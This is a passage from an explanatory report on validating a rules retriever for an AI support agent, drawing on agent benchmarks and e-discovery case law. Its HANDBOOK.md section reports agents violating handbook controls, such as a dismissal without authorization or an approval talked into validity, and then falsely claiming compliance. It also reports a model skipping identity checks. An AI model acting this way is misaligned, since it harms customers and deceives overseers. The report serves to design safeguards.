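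Substitutes can't explain most of the result, because 59 of the 79 wrong assertions were inapplicable. The retrieved assertions were much closer to the situation than random ones (average cosine similarity 0.55 versus 0.26), but no closer to the gold rule. They may have helped by repeating relevant facts about the booking. They were also about twice as long as the random ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and content.

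The score without any rule probably exaggerates how much a missing rule matters. A classifier that always answered "verify" would score about 0.22, so this one had nearly stopped distinguishing between cases. Every training example had included a rule, so an input without one may have lowered the score partly because it was unfamiliar, and not only because it lacked information.

### What the small difference doesn't show

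The result doesn't establish that retrieved assertions are as good as gold rules. The interval allows for a loss of 0.23, which would lower the score to 0.37, not far above that of random assertions. Before the test, the researchers decided that a loss of up to 0.05 would be small enough to ignore. The 85 decisions come from only 15 tasks, so the interval is far too wide to show that the loss is that small. If there were truly no difference, ruling out a loss of 0.05 would take roughly 290 tasks, and the airline part of the benchmark has 50.

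The loss in score also depended on how the researchers trained the classifier. It rose to as much as 0.16 for undertrained versions and was 0.15 for the most intensively trained one, which scored highest with the gold rule. A model that uses rules better may lose more when one is missing. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, assertions from one retriever gave a higher score than the gold rule (0.53 compared with 0.47), which mainly shows how noisy these comparisons are.

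Macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish between approving a forbidden refund and blocking a permitted one, which is what a policy team most needs to know. Two retrievers could produce the same score even if one caused far more harmful approvals.

Test material can distort the recall figures too. When Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein added the benchmark's descriptions of each scenario to the search query, recall rose to as much as 58 percent for the airline and 78 percent for retail. They excluded these results because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the correct resolution, so the descriptions reveal information that a real system wouldn't have. The scoring was also more generous because it credited the best match among several gold rules. The shop would get similarly inflated results if it searched with a support ticket's closing notes instead of the customer's messages.

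Research on question answering also finds that retrieval quality is only loosely related to answer quality. In *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), recall in the top five results explained only 8.5 percent of the variation in answer quality on one dataset. Also accounting for whether the answer reached the model's prompt raised this to 25.7 percent. For 27 percent of the questions where retrieval was perfect, the system cut the answer when it trimmed the documents to fit the prompt. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) found no retrieval score that robustly predicted answer quality on new topics.

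### When the agent has the whole handbook

Perfect recall doesn't guarantee correct decisions either. The airline classifier scored only 0.60 even with the gold rule, and agents in τ-Knowledge failed most tasks even when they received exactly the required documents.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have every rule available. Each of the benchmark's 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A typical request is to deal with today's unread emails according to the handbook. The researchers changed details such as spending limits and who may approve what, so that no two tasks have the same rules. Programs check 824 criteria, 28 percent of which cover things the agent must not do.

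An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2 percent of its attempts. A later leaderboard on the *DAYJOB* page of Surge AI, which built the benchmark, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 52.3 percent. Agents are improving quickly at these tasks, but the leader still fails almost half of its attempts.

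These failures include mistakes such as putting a meeting in the wrong slot, as well as violated prohibitions, and a single mistake is enough to fail. When the researchers allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9 to about 46 percent, but they note that the missed criterion was often a control such as an approval requirement.

From reading failed attempts, Panavas and colleagues describe four recurring problems:

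- **A request overrides the rule.** A vice president emailed an order to dismiss an employee, but the handbook required written authorization from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt they examined. In one of these, it searched for the authorization, found none and went ahead.
- **The agent ignores the result of a check.** An expense of $7,500 needed a manager's approval, and the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's account, then talked itself into believing that it belonged to the finance controller.
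- **The agent skips the check.** A pharmacy's rules prohibited submitting lab results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted one that was a day too old without opening the file, although the date was in the filename.
- **The final report claims compliance.** Nearly every failed attempt ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

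The researchers don't say how common each problem is. But the agents had usually found the handbook and quoted from it, so better retrieval would not have prevented these errors. Because of the last problem, the shop also can't find out whether the agent followed a rule by asking it.

### Adding the missed rule and running the situation again

Since recall can look worse or better than the decisions it supports, the shop should test the decisions directly. For a random sample of known misses, it can add the missed rule and see whether the agent acts differently:

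1. Restore each conversation and the records to the moment before the agent acted, with copies of the tools that have no real effects.
2. Run the agent 16 times with the original prompt and 16 times with the missed rule added.
3. Run it another 16 times with an inapplicable rule of similar length, to check whether extra text alone changes the action.
4. Ask someone who can't see which prompt was used to judge whether each action was right and how much harm it would do.

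The repeated runs are necessary because a model can act differently on the same prompt. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) used repeated runs to test whether deleting apparently useless reasoning changed an agent's next action. The researchers sampled 16 actions with the text and 16 without it, then shuffled the 32 actions between the two groups 2,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed.

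Suppose the shop's agent sends the postal label in 14 of 16 runs without the battery rule and in 5 of 16 with it. If the rule had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 times in 1,000. If the agent instead sent the label in 10 of the 16 runs with the rule, the result would be inconclusive, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance 22 percent of the time.

Deleting the apparently useless reasoning significantly changed the next action in 10.5 percent of turns. But the significance threshold was 5 percent, so up to about half of those changes could be chance. The shop should therefore estimate the total effect of its misses by averaging the differences across the whole sample, including those that aren't significant.

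How the shop adds the rule can affect the result. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents often acted even though a record they needed was missing. When shown the relevant tool responses again, Qwen acted in 13 of 43 cases instead of 23, and DeepSeek acted in 18 instead of 23. The shop should add the missed rule where its retriever would have put it and in the same format, without drawing special attention to it. If the prompt has room for only 20 rules, the missed rule should replace one of the others.

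A change in the action isn't necessarily an improvement, so the shop needs to compare correctness:

| Without the rule | With the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The miss caused the error |
| Right | Right | The model or another rule already covered the case |
| Wrong | Wrong | The agent disregards the rule or lacks a necessary fact |
| Right | Wrong | The rule distracts the agent or conflicts with another rule |

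The third row includes cases like the restricted file in Wu and Gong's experiment, where the rule can't help until the shop gives the agent access to the relevant records.

The case in the fourth row also occurs in practice. *SkillCycle* (2026) describes a rule for an agent that moves objects around a simulated home. The agent succeeded 15 times without the rule and 9 times with it, because the rule led the agent to pick up objects it had already delivered. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) examined a rule that tells an agent to check names against a contact list before requesting payments. The rule's average effect was close to zero (−0.03), but it helped with shared expenses (+0.50) and hurt in single-app tasks (−0.67). An average over all situations could make an important rule look useless, so the shop should test each rule in situations where it applies.

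### Weighting misses by harm

With severity-weighted recall, the battery rule gets the same weight every time it applies. The rerun test can instead measure the harm that each miss causes in its own situation:

harm of a miss = Σ (p₀ − p₁) × h, summed over the possible actions,

where p₀ is the probability of an action without the rule, p₁ is its probability with the rule and h is its harm. If the customer has already agreed to bring the laptop to the shop, missing the battery rule may cause no harm at all.

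Suppose the retriever missed 3,000 pairs in a month and the shop tests a random sample of 40:

| Error that the rule would prevent | Misses | Average fall in its probability | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Unclear reply | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong refund | 3 | 0.4 | 50 | 60 |
| Damaged battery sent by post | 1 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 |

The misses in the sample add up to 663 units of harm, which implies about 49,700 for the month. Nine tenths of that comes from one battery miss. If that miss had been harmless, the estimate would have been about 4,700. At 95 percent confidence, there could have been anywhere from about 2 to 395 similar misses in the month. The shop should therefore test more misses of its most serious rules, then correct for the uneven sampling as before.

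### What the rerun test overlooks

The test covers only misses that labellers have recognised, so it shares their blind spots.

Adding missed rules one at a time can also overlook rules that only work together. An agent may need both the rule about cancelling for an insured reason and the definition of an insured reason. If the retriever missed both, adding either one alone might change nothing, and the shop would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The shop should also run each situation with all the missed rules added at once.

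Sixteen runs are too few to reliably detect rare errors. If the agent sends a dangerous label in 5 percent of runs, there is a 44 percent chance that it won't send one in 16 runs. The shop needs many more runs to test for serious errors.

Some rules have no immediate effect on the action but change what happens later. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from a search agent's results and replayed the rest of its search. In one case, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named the governor but not the party looked useless by itself, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

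Across 23,322 such deletions, a document's usefulness when read alone had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its effect on the search. About 36 percent of the documents helped the agent even though they didn't improve the answer when read alone. An alternative measure put this share at 27 percent, and the experiment used only one fairly small model, so the exact figure may not carry over to other agents.

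A rule that tells the agent to ask why a customer is cancelling works similarly. The shop can see its effect only by continuing the conversation with a simulated customer, whose behaviour can affect the result. In an experiment described below, one model changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity in 32 percent of tasks with one simulated customer and 10 percent with another.

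A missed rule that is harmless now may matter after the model changes. If the agent makes the right decision without the rule, it may be relying on the current model's default behavior, and Wu and Gong warn that model updates can raise or lower violation rates unpredictably. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

### Enforcing critical rules inside the tools

One way for the shop to avoid depending on retrieval for its most serious rules is to keep them in the prompt permanently. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on the simulated bank from τ-Knowledge. They added three files, totalling about 4,600 tokens, that explained how to talk to customers, search the documents and carry out banking procedures.

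When the agents already had exactly the documents they needed, the files didn't help. The agents solved 36 tasks only with the files and 49 only without them. When they had to search for documents, they solved 37 tasks only with the files and 22 only without them. Neither result is significant alone, but the difference between them is (p = 0.016). This fits the researchers' explanation that permanent instructions mainly supply information that retrieval misses.

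The files also made some agents more careful. The bank's agents must verify a customer's identity before making changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke this rule in 41.7 percent of tasks when it was given the required documents. The files reduced this to 15.6 percent, but the model's success rate also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 percent.

Lim and colleagues then tried two ways of enforcing the rule with software. The first divided each conversation into stages and tried to restrict changes to the stage after verification. In the second, a check in front of the tools blocked any change attempted before verification and told the agent to verify first. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

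| Enforcement | Tasks with an unauthorized change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Stages | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check at the tools | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The stages failed because the software had to infer which stage a conversation was in, and a wrong inference could let an agent make a change. With the check at the tools, none of the 467 changes happened before verification. The code enforces the rule whether or not the retriever finds it or the model follows it. But the experiment covered only one rule and one model, and the agent had all the documents it needed.

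Writing such checks for a whole policy is harder. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into checks on tool calls. The share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for an airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for a retailer. These figures cover only the rules the researchers had encoded for scoring. The airline's starting rate would have been 36.8 percent under a more lenient reading of its requirement that customers confirm changes.

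Automatic translation can introduce new errors. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a check that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. An automatic review repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline's draft rules because they couldn't work as written. During development, Yu, Kim and Choi found another check that blocked 95.9 percent of a tool's calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly. The shop should therefore run each new check on past conversations to see what legitimate work it would block.

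For the battery rule, the label tool could block the postal label for any product with a lithium battery until the customer has answered a question about swelling, heat and leaks. Like the scope tags described earlier, this works even if the customer never mentions a battery. The answer should come directly from the customer, through a form for example, because an agent that skips a check may still report that the check passed.

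Checks on tool calls can't enforce rules about what an agent says. If the agent promises compensation that the customer didn't ask for, or gives dangerous advice about a swollen battery, there may be no tool call to block. The shop still depends on the retriever to find those rules and the model to follow them.

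## How much recall is enough, and who checks

The shop has to decide how much recall to require for the rules it can't build into its tools. Sampling can show whether a retriever reached 80 or 95 percent, but not which is enough. Courts have faced the same question about document searches for more than a decade without setting a general figure, and the two sides in a lawsuit often settle it between themselves.

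### Why the law sets no percentage

Rule 26 limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. It lists six factors, none of which measures completeness: the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the documents would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, point out that the rule doesn't define a successful search and that federal courts have offered little general guidance.

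A review is not necessarily complete once recall reaches 75 or 80 percent, despite the common belief that it is. A patent case that depends on a few technical documents may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. High recall can also involve too much wasted effort. A review with 95 percent recall and 10 percent precision selects nine irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

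A high recall target can add a great deal to the cost of review, because each further gain in recall takes more reading than the last. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020) as one of the few public records of review costs. In that case, the total cost for a collection of 322,524 documents was $791,700, or about $2.45 per document. The lawyers' review took 3,621 hours, and the court awarded hundreds of thousands of dollars for it.

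### What courts and parties have accepted

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law" that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review if it wanted to. A later order in the case set up a validation protocol to determine whether each side had produced enough. Twigger writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that courts in the early decisions asked whether the process was reasonable and cooperative, not whether it reached a particular number.

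A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case gave a figure for recall. It came from Maura Grossman, of Grossman and Cormack, whom the judge had brought in as special master, a neutral expert who handles disputes for the court. Bauer, in a Richmond law journal, explains that the order required a subject matter expert to estimate recall at the end of each review. An estimate of roughly 70 to 80 percent was consistent with an adequate review, but "not the sole indicator" of one. Twigger says lawyers have generally treated this range as defensible.

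An agreed recall figure is ambiguous unless the parties say which stage it covers. If the software finds 75 percent of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise only 70 percent of those, overall recall is about 53 percent.

Four recent orders from one federal district, Northern California, show how much the terms vary. Three came within about a week of each other in summer 2026.

| Case | Required level | What the other side gets |
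|---|---|---|
| *In re Uber* (2024) | None | Recall and prevalence |
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026) | None | A description of the process, without results |
| *FTC v. Uber* (2026) | 75% recall | 300 irrelevant documents from the training set |
| *James v. Cerebras* (2026) | Elusion of no more than 3% | Recall, precision, elusion and the AI's prompts |

In the 2024 Uber case, brought by passengers who alleged sexual assault, the parties agreed that Uber would disclose its recall but disagreed about the counts behind it. The counts matter because they affect how precise the estimate is. If recall is 80 percent because the review found 8 of 10 relevant documents in a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval is 44 to 97 percent. If the review found 320 of 400, the interval is 76 to 84 percent.

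In the 2026 case, the Federal Trade Commission asked the court to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge refused. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and described this as a quarter of its production, which implies about 72,000 in total. If all 72,000 were relevant and made up 75 percent of the relevant documents, reaching 85 percent would have required about 9,600 more.

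In an antitrust suit by Premium subscribers, LinkedIn planned to use Relativity aiR, a tool based on a large language model, to decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant, with people checking samples of its decisions. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers, and Judge Beeler refused. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the parties' protocol required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using technology-assisted review (TAR), and the plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency in what they had received before they could investigate the search itself.

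DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck co-wrote after retiring as a judge, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions about relevance. But the plaintiffs hadn't challenged that use, so the court didn't have to decide whether the tool was accurate enough. In December 2025, a British tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It accepted AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

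The most detailed terms come from a copyright suit by authors against the AI company Cerebras, in which the two sides negotiated a protocol and the judge approved it. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its main requirements. A party that uses AI to select documents has to identify the model and its version, describe any filtering done before the AI ran, and disclose every prompt. It has three business days to report a change to a prompt. It also has to label a sample of the excluded documents large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents.

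If elusion exceeds 3 percent, the parties have to meet and agree on corrections. Twigger considers this limit "pretty aggressive", but whether it is depends on prevalence. Suppose the AI excludes 90 percent of a collection and elusion is exactly 3 percent:

| Share of the collection that is relevant | Recall at 3% elusion |
|---|---|
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 73% |

The party must also report recall, so its opponent would notice a recall of 10 percent, but only elusion has a limit that triggers corrections. That limit would be useless for the shop, where a retriever that never returned an applicable rule would still have an elusion of about 0.3 percent.

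Two years earlier, the same judge had handled a dispute over sample sizes in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. According to Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 points, while OpenAI proposed 95 percent and 5 points. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms would require a sample of about 3,380 documents, and OpenAI's about 385. The two sides also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. For a rare kind of document, that choice may matter more than the sample size.

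### Should manual review face the same test?

Before TAR, courts generally trusted a lawyer's statement that the search had been reasonable unless the other side showed that something was missing. Bauer explains that judges wanted statistics for TAR because they couldn't see how it worked, and because one product's good results were little evidence that another product would work well.

Measuring recall then raised doubts about lawyers' own review. In Grossman and Cormack's 2011 experiment, recall across five topics ranged from 25 to 80 percent for human reviewers and from 67 to 87 percent for technology-assisted review (TAR). A Relativity study that Ahmadia and colleagues cite puts human reviewers at about 55 percent and the company's own generative AI at 96 percent, though the company has an obvious interest in that comparison. If a court required 70 percent recall only when lawyers used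 software, it could push them towards manual review, the less complete method.

In their model protocol, The Future Society and IEEE describe the complaint that a party adopting technology-assisted review (TAR) to save money can end up in long negotiations over positions that "would never be questioned in the absence of TAR". Their protocol applies the same validation to manual review and TAR. So did the order in *Broiler Chicken*, written by Grossman, who has a stake in TAR's success. Bauer expects such a rule to favour TAR, because if a manual review fails validation, people may have to reread the documents one by one.

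In *Schulte*, Beeler achieved equal treatment in the opposite way, by giving the software the deference that lawyers had traditionally received. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) notes that the court judged the tool by reasonableness and proportionality and set no stricter standard for AI. This is consistent, but it leaves the other side with no measurement of either method. The *Broiler Chicken* approach seems better where sampling is practical, because a missing document does the same harm whether a person or a program overlooked it.

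The shop could also test its employees by giving trained staff 100 past situations, asking which rules apply, and scoring their answers against the same blind labels used for the retriever. This would show whether the retriever does better than the people it replaces, but not whether either is good enough. If employees remembered the battery rule 60 percent of the time, a retriever with 75 percent recall would be better but still miss the rule in a quarter of the cases where it applies.

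### Showing the other side what was left out

If a party's lawyers read a request too narrowly, they will probably make the same mistake when they label the validation sample. The other side could spot the error by reading some of the rejected documents, which is why requesting parties ask for them.

Producing parties reply that they have no duty to hand over irrelevant documents. They also object to revealing how they trained or instructed the software. A prompt can show what a lawyer thinks the case is about, and American law generally protects that kind of thinking as "work product". Twigger cites two recent rulings that protected prompts on this ground. Ahmadia and colleagues worry that lawyers will avoid AI tools if they expect their opponents to see everything they typed.

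Courts haven't settled the issue. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds no set standard for how much a user of technology-assisted review (TAR) must disclose. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* suggests that the result in *Schulte* may depend on the protocol the parties had already agreed to. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the *Schulte* plaintiffs asked the court for much the same information that the *Cerebras* parties had volunteered.

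In July 2026, Uber had to show the Federal Trade Commission 300 training documents it considered irrelevant. In the passengers' lawsuit in June 2025, Uber instead wanted to check the other side's choices. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that the court let Uber read samples of plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had marked relevant, and negotiate over the rest.

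A sample of 300 can reveal a serious disagreement about relevance. If Uber had wrongly rejected 5 percent of such documents, the Commission would expect to find about 15 errors in the sample. If it found none, it could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was no more than 1 percent. But these documents came from the set that trained the software, so the Commission can't use them to estimate how many relevant documents the finished search missed.

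Ahmadia and colleagues recommend usually disclosing the method, the sample size and the results with their confidence intervals, but not the lawyers' analysis of individual errors. They also recommend labelling the validation sample twice, with reviewers first working without knowledge of the original decisions. Reviewers then see each decision they disagreed with, may revise their own label, and record every change.

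The second pass can correct real mistakes, but it also lets the party's own reviewers explain away misses. Suppose they first mark 100 documents relevant, and the search found 75 of them. If they then decide that 10 of the 25 missed documents weren't relevant after all, recall rises from 75 to 83 percent. A report should give both figures, and someone independent should read the 10 documents.

### What carries over to rules

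A retrieval-based system is even harder to check from outside. ComplexDiscovery observes that only the party that did the search has the data to measure elusion, so the *Schulte* plaintiffs have to find a gap before they can see the numbers. They can at least look for missing email threads or compare the documents with other sources, but a customer who receives a postal label has no way to know that a battery rule existed. An operator that had to measure recall only after a customer identified a missing rule would therefore rarely have to measure it.

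The legal idea of proportionality does apply here, but it leads to different recall targets for different rules. Suppose the battery rule applies 100 times a month. At 75 percent recall, the retriever misses it 25 times. If each miss raises the chance that the agent posts a damaged battery by 60 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the shop will post about 15 more damaged batteries a month.

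The shop can instead start from the number of errors it is willing to accept:

highest acceptable miss rate = acceptable errors / (times the rule applies × rise in the chance of an error per miss).

If the shop will accept one such battery a year, the retriever can miss the rule in at most 1 / (1,200 × 0.6), or 0.14 percent, of the cases where it applies, which means 99.86 percent recall. To certify this at 95 percent confidence, the shop would need about 2,160 such cases without a single miss, which would take 21 or 22 months to collect at 100 cases a month. A check inside the label tool is a much better way to protect against this error.

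The same formula gives a lower target when little is at stake. Suppose a rule about explaining delivery times applies 1,000 times a month, each miss raises the chance of an unclear reply by 50 percentage points, and the shop will accept 100 unclear replies. The retriever may then miss the rule 20 percent of the time. For rules like this, a recall target in the range lawyers use is reasonable.

### An acceptance statement

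Ahmadia and colleagues recommend writing a validation plan before a review begins. The *Insulin Pricing* case shows what can happen otherwise. The parties agreed that the review needed a stopping point, but Exterro reports that they disputed when to determine it. The shop could write an acceptance statement like this one before anyone opens the test data:

| Item | What the shop states |
|---|---|
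| System | One frozen version of the retriever, the rules and the agent, with 20 rules returned per situation |
| Population | All written customer conversations in October, including those that customers abandoned |
| Unit | One situation per conversation, just before the agent acts or makes a promise; a rule counts as returned if it reached the prompt |
| Critical rules (5) | The tools enforce these, so the shop tests the tools and doesn't rely on retrieval |
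| Serious rules (45) | The retriever returns every applicable one in at least 95% of the situations where any applies |
| Ordinary rules (950) | Average recall per situation is at least 80% |
| Labellers | Two people who didn't build the retriever and can't see its choices; a third settles disagreements |
| Confidence | 95% for both targets together |
| Exclusions | Phone calls, languages other than English, and facts missing from both the conversation and the shop's records |
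| Also reported | Precision, every missed serious rule, and every serious rule that never applied in the sample |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the system changes or monitoring raises an alarm |

To keep the total chance of error at 5 percent, the shop allows 2.5 percent for each target. For the serious rules, it draws random situations until it has 110 in which at least one applies. The retriever passes if it returned every applicable serious rule in at least 109 of them. If serious rules apply in 4 percent of situations, the labellers must read about 2,750 conversations and check each against 45 rules.

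For the ordinary rules, the labellers take 100 random situations in which at least one applies and judge all 950 rules for each. The shop then picks one applicable rule at random from each situation. The retriever passes if it returned the chosen rule in at least 89 of the 100 situations. This leaves some labels unused, but it keeps the results independent, so the exact binomial calculation is valid even if the retriever tends to miss several rules in the same situation.

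Both tests are strict. A retriever that returns every applicable serious rule in 99 percent of the relevant situations would pass the first test about 70 percent of the time. One with 90 percent average recall for ordinary rules would pass the second about as often. If the two results were independent, a retriever performing at exactly these levels would fail at least one test about half the time. The shop may prefer larger samples, but it has to choose them now. Ahmadia and colleagues say that litigants can agree to accept a disappointing result if improving it would cost too much. For serious rules, the customers who bear the risk have no part in such an agreement, so the shop should fix the retriever or limit what the agent may do.

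Some of the 45 serious rules may apply only once or twice in the sample, or never. The shop should list these rules by name and test them with written situations, as described earlier. It should report those results separately, since they don't come from real conversations.

The expiry date matters because software can change without the shop deciding to change it. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new validation when the instructions, the underlying model or the documents change substantially. The *Cerebras* protocol requires a party to disclose each model's version, and Twigger wonders whether the party must disclose again every time a supplier updates its tool. If the shop can't keep its supplier from changing the model, it should at least arrange to be told of changes, so that it can withdraw the statement and recalibrate.

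### Who could check it

The shop's own staff could check the statement most cheaply, if they don't report to the engineers whose retriever they are testing. An outside auditor would have less reason to want the retriever to pass. The auditor could read customers' conversations and confidential fraud rules under a duty of secrecy, so the shop has a weaker excuse for withholding its unreturned pairs than a litigant has for withholding material from an opponent. A special master is a useful model, as a neutral person who can see material that neither side would show the other.

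If the shop buys the agent from a vendor, it is in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Schulte*, because the vendor holds the logs and may not be obliged to measure anything. The shop should therefore negotiate the acceptance statement, including access to the logs and the right to choose the sample, before signing the contract.

In 2020, Grossman and Cormack wrote that a recognised body would ideally certify e-discovery tools and the methods for validating them, but that none had done so. Three years later, The Future Society and IEEE published their model protocol, which litigants can adopt but which doesn't certify products. They also distinguish general benchmarks from tests of the results in a particular case, and argue that both are necessary. A certified retriever could still fail on an organisation's own rules, so it would still need to be tested on a local sample.

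Twigger points out that the duties in the *Cerebras* protocol exist because the parties agreed to them, and that the federal rules don't require parties to disclose prompts, validation methods or elusion. The shop shouldn't assume that a general AI audit will measure its recall. It should ask whether the auditor will label pairs that the retriever left out. An auditor who only confirms that the shop has a testing procedure could approve a system that misses half of its serious rules.

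The auditor should also draw the sample and keep a record of every attempt. Otherwise the shop could fail the test, draw another 110 situations and report only the second result.
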